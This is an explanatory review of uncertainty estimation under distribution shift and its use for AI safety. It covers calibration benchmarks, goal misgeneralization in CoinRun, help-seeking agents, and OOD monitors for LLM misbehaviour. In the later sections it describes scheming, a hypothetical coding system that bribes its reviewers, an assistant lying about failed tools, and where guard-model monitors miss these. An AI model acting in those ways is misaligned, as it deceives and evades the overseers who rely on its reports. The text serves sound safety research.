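A model that loses accuracy in fog can still be useful if its confidence falls by the same amount. In June 2019, Ovadia and colleagues at Google and DeepMind tested whether this happens. They compared the main methods of estimating uncertainty on the same data while increasing the shift step by step. They cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* on the importance of robustness to shifted and foreign inputs.

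### Seven methods on the same data

The researchers compared plain softmax confidence, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of ten networks, and variational inference, which learns a normal distribution for each weight. They also tested two variants that needed less computation because they applied dropout or variational inference only to a network's last layer. They left out detectors that learn from known outliers, because the other methods don't use that information. They tuned the methods only on unshifted data, as a developer who can't foresee the shift would have to.

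| Training data | Gradual or partial shift | Foreign data |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Rotated or moved sideways | Printed letters |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 16 distortions at five strengths | House numbers (SVHN) |
| ImageNet photographs | 16 distortions at five strengths | None |
| Newsgroup posts on ten topics | Posts on ten other topics | Sentences from another collection |
| Online advertisements (Criteo) | Some features replaced at random | None |

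The 80 image distortions came from the ImageNet-C benchmark. In the advertising task, the model predicted whether someone would click on an ad. The random replacements imitated how product or user categories appear and disappear over time.

### How calibration changed with distortion

Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as the distortions grew stronger. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) over all 80 distorted versions of each image test set. A quarter of the versions had an error at or above the upper quartile.

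| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |
| Variational inference | 6.4% | 18.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Last-layer dropout | 13.6% | 29.2% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
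| Last-layer variational inference | 13.5% | 27.5% | 10.6% | 14.8% |

Dropout and ensembles had similar median calibration errors on CIFAR-10, but ensembles did much better on the versions that were hardest to calibrate. Ensembles also had the best median Brier score on both image datasets. On ImageNet, ensembles scored 0.667, plain softmax 0.733 and dropout 0.754. These scores add up the squared errors over all classes, so the worst possible score is 2. Although dropout was better calibrated than plain softmax on ImageNet, its probabilities were less accurate overall.

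One likely reason is that distortion makes an ensemble's members disagree, which lowers the averaged confidence even if each member stays confident.

Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the plain and dropout networks to check whether ensembles did better only because they had more weights. The doubling did not improve accuracy or calibration under medium or strong distortion. Abe and colleagues later found that one wide network could match an ensemble of four, so the result may depend on how large the single network is.

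Most of the benefit came from the first five networks, although adding more, up to 50, still helped slightly. Dropout requires storing only one network, but the researchers ran it 128 times per image, so it took more computation per prediction than the ensemble of ten.

The advertising results were less clear. Ensembles had the best Brier scores until the researchers randomised more than about 60% of the features, when dropout overtook ensembles. Dropout also had a lower median ECE (8.5%) than ensembles (10.0%) or plain softmax (9.7%).

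### Why one temperature can't follow a changing error rate

Temperature scaling worked well under mild shift. On the least affected quarter of the distorted CIFAR-10 sets, its ECE was at most 2.2%, compared with at most 3.1% for ensembles. Temperature scaling failed under stronger shift because developers fit the temperature once, on familiar data, and the error rate changes as the data shifts.

The logits of the two-class model described earlier always differ by 2.94. The model is right 80% of the time on familiar photographs, and a temperature of 2.1 corrects its confidence from 95% to 80%. Suppose blur then lowers its accuracy but leaves the logits unchanged.

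| Accuracy | Confidence at a temperature of 2.1 | Gap | Temperature needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0 points | 2.1 |
| 70% | 80% | 10 points | 3.5 |
| 60% | 80% | 20 points | 7.3 |
| 51% | 80% | 29 points | 74 |

In a real network, the logits usually move closer together as images get worse, so confidence falls, but often too slowly. If the difference between them shrinks from 2.94 to 2 while accuracy drops to 60%, confidence is still 72%. Developers could fit a new temperature for each level of blur, but they would need labelled photographs at each level.

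On the advertising data, temperature scaling made calibration worse, raising the median ECE from 9.7% to 11.3%. This could happen if the network was slightly underconfident on familiar data. The fitted temperature would then be below 1 and would raise confidence even after shift had made the network overconfident.

### Variational inference beyond handwritten digits

Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits but by far the best Brier score on heavily shifted ones. It made fewer confident errors than the other methods. It did not keep this advantage on the larger tasks. The researchers had to limit it to some of the layers, remove batch normalization and choose the starting weights carefully to make it work on CIFAR-10. They found it difficult to use on ImageNet or with their text network.

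On the advertising data it failed, with a Brier score of 0.512 and an ECE of about 25% at every quartile. A model that always predicted "no click" with near certainty would score about the same, since about a quarter of the examples were clicks. A researcher who had tested only on digits would have recommended the wrong method for most of the other tasks.

### Confidence on foreign data

Most methods gave confident predictions when a digit classifier received printed letters. On text, only ensembles consistently gave higher-entropy predictions for posts about new topics than for posts about familiar ones. The two last-layer methods made mistakes with higher confidence than plain softmax did.

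Although temperature scaling had failed under strong distortion, it gave the highest entropy of any method when CIFAR-10 classifiers received images of house numbers. But a temperature above 1 also raises entropy on normal images, so this result doesn't show that a threshold could separate the two kinds of image. Ensembles had both high entropy on the house numbers and high accuracy on photographs.

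Ovadia and colleagues also tested the methods on the bacterial DNA that Ren and colleagues had used. Ensembles again did best. But on a mixture of known and foreign sequences, even when ensembles were at least 90% confident, fewer than 65% of their predictions were right.

### Shifts that the study could not test

The image distortions are fixed in advance, so the study can't show what an attacker could achieve. Hein and colleagues had already shown that noise adjusted to mislead a classifier can get higher confidence than nearly all real images.

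The study also tested only models that label inputs from fixed test sets, so it doesn't measure how mistakes can compound when an agent's actions affect what it observes next. For example, a robot that confidently takes a wrong turn may end up somewhere even less familiar and make further mistakes there.

The test also covers only distortions that someone thought of in advance. Good calibration under 80 known distortions is some evidence of good calibration under a new one, but the reversal between digits and photographs shows how much the best method can depend on the test. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) points out that studies of this kind assume the input still determines the answer. But a video may lack the evidence needed to answer a question about it, and a model should then be uncertain however familiar the video looks. The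 strongest blur and noise in the 2019 test may also leave images with barely enough evidence to classify them.

### Intensive-care patients

In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) argued that tests on artificially corrupted data were not enough to show that uncertainty methods were safe for hospitals. They trained networks to predict whether intensive-care patients would die in hospital, using data from the first 48 hours of each stay. They used two datasets, which covered about 21,000 and 38,000 stays. Most of the networks reached an AUROC of about 85%.

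The researchers first multiplied one randomly chosen feature by factors from 10 to 10,000. For most methods, including ordinary ensembles, detection got worse as the value became more extreme, and it fell far below the 50% expected from guessing. Hein and colleagues similarly found that a network's confidence can keep rising far from its training data. Two simple models of the inputs, which don't predict deaths, did not have this problem.

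A more realistic test left whole groups of patients out of training, such as people with epilepsy or those admitted as emergencies, and measured whether the methods could detect them. Newborns were easy to detect, but the methods failed on nearly every other group. Failing to detect unfamiliar patients need not be dangerous if the predictions remain accurate, and predictions did transfer well between the two datasets. For emergency admissions, however, the AUROC for predicting death was only 71–74%, and the uncertainty scores were barely better than guessing at identifying these patients as unfamiliar, so doctors would have received worse predictions with no warning.

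### Larger pretrained models

The networks in the 2019 study were small by later standards. Minderer and colleagues confirmed that calibration gets worse with distortion but found that it worsens more slowly in Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers. They also qualified the 2019 conclusion that good calibration on familiar data usually doesn't carry over to shifted data. The 2019 study had compared ways to estimate uncertainty, whereas they compared network designs and found that those with the best combinations of accuracy and calibration on ImageNet were also the best on several natural shifts.

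*Plex* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022) tested pretrained image and language models with up to a billion parameters on 40 datasets. It combined large models with changes to the last layer and an efficient form of ensembling in which the members share most of their weights. For images, these additions reduced ECE on shifted data by about three percentage points. Ordinary ensembles still helped, but a single larger model tended to beat an ensemble of four smaller ones that together needed about as much computation.

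In a medical test on retinal scans, an earlier ensemble of networks without pretraining classified 91.6% of familiar scans correctly, compared with 90.0% for Plex. On scans from another country, taken with different equipment, Plex was more accurate (88.8% to 87.6%), and its negative log likelihood was about half the ensemble's. Plex's uncertainty estimates were still unreliable on these scans. Referring the most uncertain cases to a doctor should make the remaining predictions more accurate, but beyond a certain referral rate, accuracy on the remaining scans fell for every model tested.

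### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Ensembles have kept their advantage in several later tests. In *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data*, Lakara, Seth and colleagues (2021) tested decision-tree models instead of neural networks and found that an ensemble of ten had less than a third of the calibration error of a single model when predicting temperatures. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 image classifiers for eight tasks, four of them medical, with real shifts such as new scanners and hospitals. Ensembles of three networks were better calibrated than single networks, and networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models were better calibrated than those trained from scratch. Ensembles of fine-tuned networks gave the best results.

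They also improved temperature scaling by adding some unrelated pictures of textures to the data used to fit the temperature. This made single networks better calibrated under shift, even for medical images, presumably by raising the fitted temperature. It often made calibration worse on familiar data, as expected from the blurred-photograph example, where a temperature of 3.5 would halve the gap at 60% accuracy but create a ten-point gap at 80%. For ensembles, adding the textures often made calibration worse even under shift.

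Severe shift can remove most of these gains. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 networks on satellite images with artificial clouds added. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clear images to 15% under the heaviest cloud, where the networks' ECEs ranged from 32% to 82%. Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles prevented these high ECEs. But the ensembles were a weak test of the method because each used five small classifiers on one shared, frozen network, so the members had the same features and probably failed on the same inputs. Replacing the final classifier with a Gaussian process roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

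In contrast to the results of Minderer and colleagues, a network's calibration on clear images barely predicted its calibration under cloud, with a rank correlation of 0.07 at medium severity. The networks may have been too similar on clear images for their ranking to be informative.

In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) tested 12 uncertainty methods on predictions of quantities such as the strength of concrete. Each method produced intervals that should contain the true value 95% of the time. On familiar data, the methods based on conformal prediction came close to this rate or exceeded it on all seven datasets. Under conditions outside the training range, such as concrete older than any training sample, the intervals from 11 of the methods contained the true value only 40–75% of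 the time on average.

The remaining method avoided most of these errors by giving no interval for 85% of the cases. Lawal and colleagues found no systematic difference in how the methods ranked under this shift, although seven datasets might be too few to reveal one. Ensembles still tended to give wider intervals where their errors were larger, but the intervals were too narrow. Tuning on familiar data didn't help either, since improvement there had almost no correlation with improvement outside the training range.

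## Agents that keep their skill and pursue the wrong goal

The detectors described so far flag inputs on which a model is likely to make mistakes. An agent can also keep its skill in a new environment but use it to pursue a goal its designers did not want. Alignment researchers worry about this more than about ordinary errors, because a competent agent can do more harm than a confused one. Since 2017, researchers have tested whether uncertainty estimates or OOD detection can prevent such failures.

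### Lava that nobody mentioned

A reinforcement learning agent maximises a reward function, which its designer usually writes with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the agent should treat this function as evidence of what the designer wants rather than as its definition. In the paper's example, a robot has to reach a target and should prefer dirt paths to grass. Its designer never thought about lava, so the reward function includes no penalty for it, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive through lava to reach the target.

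The reward for a path is wᵀφ, where φ counts the cells of each terrain on the path and w gives each terrain a weight. The designer writes the weights w̃, which may differ from the true weights w. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the designer is more likely to choose a given w̃ if it leads to good behaviour, judged by w, in the training environment. Bayes' rule then gives

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β wᵀφ̃) / Z(w),

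where φ̃ is the average terrain count when the robot follows w̃ in training, β measures how good the designer is at writing reward functions, and Z(w) sums the same exponential over all the reward functions the designer could have written. The training environment contains no lava, so the lava entry of φ̃ is zero whatever the designer writes. The weight of lava therefore drops out of both the exponential and Z(w). The robot learns about dirt and grass from the designer's choice, but it learns nothing about lava and remains as uncertain about it as it was at the start.

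Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose the target is worth 20 points and each dirt cell costs 1. A straight route crosses four dirt cells and two lava cells, while a detour crosses ten dirt cells. The robot assigns equal probability to three possible weights for lava.

| Route | Lava weight −10 | Lava weight 0 | Lava weight +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
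| Straight | −4 | 16 | 36 | 16 | −4 |
| Detour | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A robot that maximises average reward takes the straight route, as it would if it were certain that lava was harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the path with the highest worst-case reward, which is the detour. Worst-case planning needs a reference point, because rewards are meaningful only relative to each other. For instance, if staying put counts as zero under every candidate reward function, a very uncertain robot will tend not to move.

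"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a simulated grid world whose training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps also contained 5% lava. Robots that used inverse reward design avoided lava far better than robots that took the reward function literally, even when they had no lava sensor and perceived each cell only as 50 numbers. Every method did worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target. Because the classifier had no "none of these" option, its labels removed the evidence that lava was new terrain, and it was likely to label at least one lava cell as a target.

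The robot's caution is also indiscriminate. It would avoid a pot of gold as carefully as lava, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect robots will need to ask their designers follow-up questions. The method works only if the robot considers a reward function close to the true one.

### Running past the coin

In the lava example, the reward function is incomplete. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when the reward function is correct. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. They trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and then tested them with the coin in random places. The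 agents still avoided the monsters and obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

In training, getting the coin and going right had always earned the same reward, and going right was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a case in which an agent earns little reward in a new environment because, though it still acts capably, it appears to optimise a different reward. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent gets stuck or acts at random.

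To separate the two, they compare two explanations of an agent's path τ:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R) and p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d).

The probability p_agt averages over agents that pursue various rewards R, while p_dev averages over "devices" d, which follow fixed rules without any goal. The weights η are prior probabilities. An agent's goal has misgeneralized if its reward is low and p_agt is higher than p_dev on average. In a small grid world, constructed paths that led to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, compared with 7% for paths that imitated a capability failure. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments, so for CoinRun the researchers relied on watching what the agents did.

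An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens across 50,000 test levels. A rule that only moved or jumped to the right collected the coin in 55.5% of them, and a trained agent collected it in 59.1%. The researchers attribute the small difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and traps. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

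Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agents ran past the coin in testing, and a larger share reduced it further. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment at DeepMind in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). When the coin was always at the end in training, making it invisible in the test levels hardly changed the agent's score. When the coin could appear anywhere in the last 20% of each training level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere.

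The remedy is easy to apply only if the developer already knows which feature to vary, and it sometimes requires a lot of variation. In a maze game, agents trained with a piece of cheese in the top right corner went to that corner even after the researchers moved the cheese. Placing the cheese at random within a small region around the corner during training did not prevent this. The agents stopped relying on location only when the region was quite large.

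In another maze, an agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training data did not show whether colour or shape mattered, so neither choice is wrong by the standard of the agent's training.

### Following the wrong leader

Shah and colleagues extend the definition beyond reinforcement learning. They say a model's goal has misgeneralized if, in the new setting, the model is capable of the intended task but its behaviour fits another goal. They count a model as capable of a task if a small amount of further training or a better prompt would make it do the task well.

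One of their agents had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and could learn the order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following, even though it could observe the penalties it was receiving, and did far worse than an agent moving at random. When they turned the agent's view upside down instead, it got stuck in one place and lost much less reward.

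An agent can also cause the distribution shift itself. In another game, agents collected apples for points and shields for protection from monsters. During training on 25-step games, the agents almost always had monsters around them. In longer games, these agents often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting the now useless shields and gathered fewer apples. Training on 100-step games solved the problem.

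A language model showed a similar pattern without any reinforcement learning. The researchers gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten example arithmetic problems, each with two unknown quantities whose values it had to ask the user for. When given 6 + 2, it asked for the value of 6 before answering. It seemed to have learned to ask at least one question.

Shah and colleagues are more concerned about future systems. They imagine a programming system that learns to get people to approve its code instead of learning to write useful code. The two goals lead to the same behaviour until the system can steal money and bribe the reviewers. They consider this story implausible but know of no technical reason to rule out such a catastrophe. They acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so the examples don't show how common it is.

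### Why confidence doesn't reveal the goal

A CoinRun agent chooses actions much as a classifier chooses classes, with a softmax over logits. Suppose it gives "right" a probability of 97% as it approaches a coin in the middle of a level. This probability reflects how strongly training favoured moving right in situations the network treats as similar. Reaching the coin and reaching the wall favoured the same action in every training level, so the probability doesn't indicate which goal the designers wanted.

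Bayes' rule shows how little the training data can settle:

P(coin | data) / P(wall | data) = P(coin) / P(wall) × P(data | coin) / P(data | wall).

If both goals predict the training data equally well, the last fraction is 1. Someone who considers the goals equally likely beforehand should still do so after 100,000 levels. A few levels with the coin elsewhere would change the odds enormously, which helps explain why 2% was enough. Ordinary training doesn't preserve this uncertainty. It produces one policy, which can give nearly all the probability to one action even though the training data supports both goals equally.

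The agent's own estimate of future reward gives no warning either. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with two parts, an actor that chose actions and a critic that estimated future reward. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher near the end of a level, but whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The critic and the actor had learned different goals. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic gave the highest value to standing just in front of it, but the actor ran through it all 114 times.

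Shah and colleagues suggest keeping an ensemble or a Bayesian network that covers all the functions consistent with the training data, and asking a person when those functions disagree. But if going right is the easiest goal to learn, an ensemble of five agents trained from different random starts may all learn it and agree, just as reward models all overrated lists. If the ensemble did cover every consistent goal, its members might disagree so often that the agent could hardly act.

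Armstrong and colleagues got closer to this idea with ACE, a proprietary method from Aligned AI. Their agent explored 50 test levels without reward information and produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. An agent that pursued the average of the two collected the coin in 65.4% of test levels. After a person chose the right goal from one picture of each, further training raised the rate to 71.7%. The paper describes the problem as solved, but the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins, and it needed access to the new environment before its final test.

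A novelty detector can help without identifying the right goal. If it detects that the coin is in an unfamiliar place, the agent can stop or ask for help before it pursues the wrong goal. This works only if the detector responds to the particular change that separates the two goals, the response comes before any harm occurs, and the agent has a safe way to wait.

### Asking for help in CoinRun

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent with the coin at the end of the level and a second, the mentor, with the coin in random places. The first agent then played levels with randomly placed coins and could request an action from the mentor. It did so when its uncertainty passed a threshold based on its training levels, for example when its top action probability was lower than in 80% of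 training situations.

The researchers tried five measures of uncertainty based on action probabilities or logits. All five did better than playing without help but significantly worse than asking for help at random moments. The agent rarely asked when it reached the coin. It mostly asked after making its mistake, when it had reached the right-hand wall and the level had not ended.

They also tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that trains a network to map normal data close to a single point and measures how far a new input lands from that point. They applied it first to the game's images and then to the agent's internal features. The second version did better, but still only about as well as asking at random, and its requests had no apparent connection to the coin.

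To see how much a good rule could achieve, Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers directly on the test levels to decide when the agent should ask. Both helpers did far better than any of the other methods. Developers couldn't train helpers this way in practice because they don't have the test environment in advance.

| Information available to the helper | Help requested, coin visible | Help requested, coin not visible |
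|---|---|---|
| Game images | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| The agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The helper that received the images asked for help when the coin was present. The other helper seemed to have learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was. The researchers conclude that the agent's features probably don't represent the coin, because the agent never needed it to earn its reward. A detector that relies on such features can't detect a change they don't represent, as Li and colleagues argued about classifiers.

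In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut sets out a research agenda based on this kind of help-seeking and reports a 2026 follow-up experiment led by Pavel Czempin. This time, the mentor took over for the rest of the level once the agent asked for help. Ensembles and Deep SVDD did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask. Two simple rules did best, one based on the probability of the agent's top action and the other asking with a small fixed probability at every step.

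The fixed-probability rule works because it gives help mostly to agents that are stuck. If an agent asks with probability q at each step, its chance of having asked within t steps is 1 − (1 − q)^t. When q is 0.2%, an agent that finishes a level in 50 steps has a 10% chance of asking, while one that is stuck at the wall for 1,000 steps has an 86% chance. The same rule was the random baseline in 2024, and it did well in both experiments. The top-action rule did much better in 2026 than in 2024, probably because the agent tends to ask at the wall, and a mentor who takes over there can go back for the coin.

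Plaut points out that asking for help late works in CoinRun only because reaching the wall is harmless. If touching the wall killed the character, help would arrive too late. All the methods had moderate success at best. Plaut suspects that moving a small yellow object is a subtler change than those in the usual OOD benchmarks. The experiments cover only a few detectors and simple games, so they are weak evidence against OOD detection in general. But the detectors failed on one of the few available tests of the problem that most concerns alignment researchers.

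### The case for caution

Plaut still sees a role for detection. The agenda starts from the claim that no amount of training can settle every case in advance. For example, a robot that learned to make coffee on an empty counter can't tell from its training whether breaking a vase would be good, bad or irrelevant. Constant supervision would be impractical, so the robot should recognise such cases itself and then ask for help or do something safe.

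Mathematical results support part of this argument. If one of two actions leads permanently to high reward and the other permanently to low reward, an agent that learns only by trial and error can't find out which is which without risking a permanent loss. Plaut and colleagues proved that an agent with a mentor can avoid this problem if what it learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. Over time, its average reward approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks for help falls toward zero. If the number of requests grew with the square root of time, for example, the agent would ask on 1% of its first 10,000 steps but only 0.1% of its first million. The proof assumes that the agent can measure exactly how similar two situations are, but in CoinRun, detectors could not even detect that the coin had moved.

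For language models, the group tried a simpler form of caution by adding prompt instructions that told the model to quit whenever it could not rule out harm. Across 12 models and 144 simulated tasks, the average safety score rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by 0.03. Plaut notes that the experiment didn't test whether a general reminder about safety would have worked as well.

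An agent with the wrong goal might not ask for help, or might hide its uncertainty. Plaut accepts that this is likely if the agent is already misaligned, and intends the method for use in training rather than for catching such agents later. The hope is to produce agents that are uncertain about their own objective and so have a reason to ask, which is close to the idea behind inverse reward design.

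### Unfamiliar conversations

A separate monitor doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Many developers already use guard models, classifiers that label a language model's conversations as safe or unsafe. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OOD detectors can help these classifiers catch kinds of misbehaviour absent from their training data.

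Existing guard models have seen so many examples that researchers can hardly find a failure that is new to them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own on a restricted dataset and tested them on seven kinds of failure that they had left out. They call this benchmark MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution. They added two detectors, the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's internal features and perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts the text. The combined score is

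S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ S_OOD(x),

with λ as large as possible without reducing detection of familiar unsafe conversations. They set the alarm threshold so that it flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table shows the share of unsafe conversations caught by monitors based on Gemma 2 9B, a model with 9 billion parameters.

| Test set | Guard model alone | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|
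| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Average | 38.8% | 45.7% |

The average includes the familiar conversations. Over the seven new kinds of failure alone, the average rises from 31% to 39%. In another family of models, adding a detector to the smallest guard model helped at least as much as making the model 20 times larger. An ensemble of five guard models did slightly worse than a single one because their scores were highly correlated.

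The improvement came entirely from four of the seven failures. Perplexity is averaged over the whole conversation, so it works well when flattery fills an answer but barely changes when an assistant claims in one sentence that a failed tool call succeeded. This lie is like the agent's run past the coin because everything around it looks normal. The scheming test is also easier than a real case might be, because the assistant writes in its reasoning that it suspects a test and plans to cause harm later.

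The detectors also flag harmless inputs that are unfamiliar. Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but with Mahalanobis distance added it flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's training data cut this to 7.6% without reducing its detection of misbehaviour. Once people had checked false alarms like these, developers could correct them with a few added examples, but they would have to repeat the work for each new kind of harmless input.

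Training the guard model on more kinds of failure was not a reliable alternative. When the researchers trained it on six of the seven new failures and tested it on the one left out, detection of hidden tool use and scheming clearly improved. For most of the others, training on six failures together was little better than combining the alarms of separate models, each trained on one of the six.

### Looking for unusual reasons

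In 2022 Paul Christiano proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for unusual reasons behind a model's output instead of unusual inputs. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond and predicts whether a camera will continue to show it. In the training data, the system predicts "yes" because the diamond is still in the vault. Later it predicts "yes" because a thief is about to place a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera. The input may look ordinary and the output is the same, but the system reached that output for a different reason.

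A detector of this kind starts with a set of trusted cases and an account of the internal process that produces the model's output in those cases. For each new case, it checks whether the same process explains the output, and raises an alarm if it doesn't. People don't need to understand what the process means or foresee the thief's method. Nobody has a general way to produce such accounts for large networks, so experiments use statistical measures of a model's internal activity instead.

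The method suits a system that behaves well for one reason and later, perhaps when it has a chance to escape supervision, acts for another. It suits CoinRun less well because the agent probably runs right for the same reason in training and testing. Its internal process would therefore look normal as it passed the coin, and even a perfect mechanistic detector might miss the failure. A detector that examined the game's images could in principle catch it.

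Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the idea on models that other researchers had trained to make systematic mistakes only in certain contexts, such as when the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. They tried many combinations of internal features and scoring rules. Some detectors separated the two kinds of context very well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. A detector could also succeed in such a test by reacting to the name rather than to a change in how the model reaches its answers. Johnston and colleagues think these techniques may already be useful where mistakes do little harm, but that high-stakes uses will probably require better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

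## The argument over whether reliability research reduces the largest risks

A detector that flagged the moved coin would have helped the CoinRun agent, but some researchers doubt that even excellent detectors and very robust models would do much to prevent a catastrophe. They expect companies to pay for reliability anyway, and to use it to deploy AI sooner. Others think that any plan for controlling advanced AI will depend on solving the same technical problem.

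### One point out of ten

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) scored ten research areas by how much they help to prevent harm from AI comparable to human extinction. Out-of-distribution robustness, for which Critch's example papers include the softmax baseline and ODIN, got 1 out of 10. Critch also gave "neglect" scores, including a forecast for 2030, to estimate how far technical progress fell short of what was necessary.

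| Research area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect, 2015 | 2020 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch calls the scores entirely subjective but gives reasons for them. Critch argues that technology companies will fund robustness without encouragement, because they can't sell products that fail whenever conditions change, and that progress will mostly help them deploy more AI faster. Critch adds that people in the field seldom think about the structure of society, so they collectively fail to see the consequences of what they help build.

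Critch also gave 1 out of 10 to preference learning, a central part of alignment work that trains AI systems on what people want, so the low score for reliability research doesn't mean that Critch preferred alignment research. Critch worried most about a world with many AI systems and many people, in which each system might serve its user well while the combined effect was disastrous. Critch scored interpretability and accountability highly because they could help institutions supervise AI and the companies that make it.

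### Whether reliability only brings deployment forward

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, commented under Critch's post that the argument seemed to assume companies deploy a system as soon as its reliability reaches a fixed level. In that case, research that improves reliability lets companies deploy sooner but doesn't make the deployed system more reliable. Christiano found it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities, for example by deploying when the sum of reliability and speed reaches a threshold.

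Suppose a company scores a system's reliability and speed from 0 to 100. Through ordinary development, reliability starts at 60 and rises by 4 points a year, while speed starts at 50 and rises by 6. The company deploys the system when a weighted average of the two reaches 80. This takes five years whatever the weights, because both scores reach 80 at that point. Now suppose robustness research adds 8 points to reliability at the start.

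| Weight on reliability | Years until deployment | Reliability at deployment | Speed at deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (Critch) | 3.0 | 80.0 | 68.0 |
| 90% | 3.3 | 81.1 | 69.7 |
| 50% (Christiano) | 4.2 | 84.8 | 75.2 |
| 0% | 5.0 | 88.0 | 80.0 |

With all the weight on reliability, the research brings deployment forward by two years and the deployed system is no more reliable than before. With equal weights, the system arrives about ten months early and keeps 4.8 of the 8 extra points. If w is the weight on reliability, and reliability and speed rise by a and b points a year, the share of the gain that survives is

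(1 − w)b / (wa + (1 − w)b).

The answer depends on how much weight reliability carries in deployment decisions. Critch accepted Christiano's description but replied that reliability dominates real deployment decisions so strongly that treating it as the only factor is roughly correct. Neither offered data. OpenAI's release of GPT-4 is some evidence against Critch. Post-training had made the model's calibration much worse, but OpenAI released it anyway, apparently because the same training made it a more useful assistant. However, calibration is only one part of reliability, and a chatbot's mistakes usually do less harm than a self-driving car's.

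Even with equal weights, deployment comes ten months sooner, which leaves less time to prepare laws and safeguards. Someone who values those months more than 4.8 points of reliability could accept Christiano's model and still agree with Critch's score.

### Properties that developers can test only in training

Christiano also questioned whether the field's central problem is as minor as the score implies. Developers want an AI system to have some property in use, such as never deceiving its operators, but they can test for it only beforehand. Christiano said that finding out whether the property will persist is basically the goal of research on out-of-distribution robustness. Christiano added that many people expect much of the harm from AI to come from behaviour that developers would have recognised as a problem if they had seen it in training. The CoinRun agent's behaviour fits this description,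 since anyone who had seen the agent run past a coin during training would have noticed the mistake.

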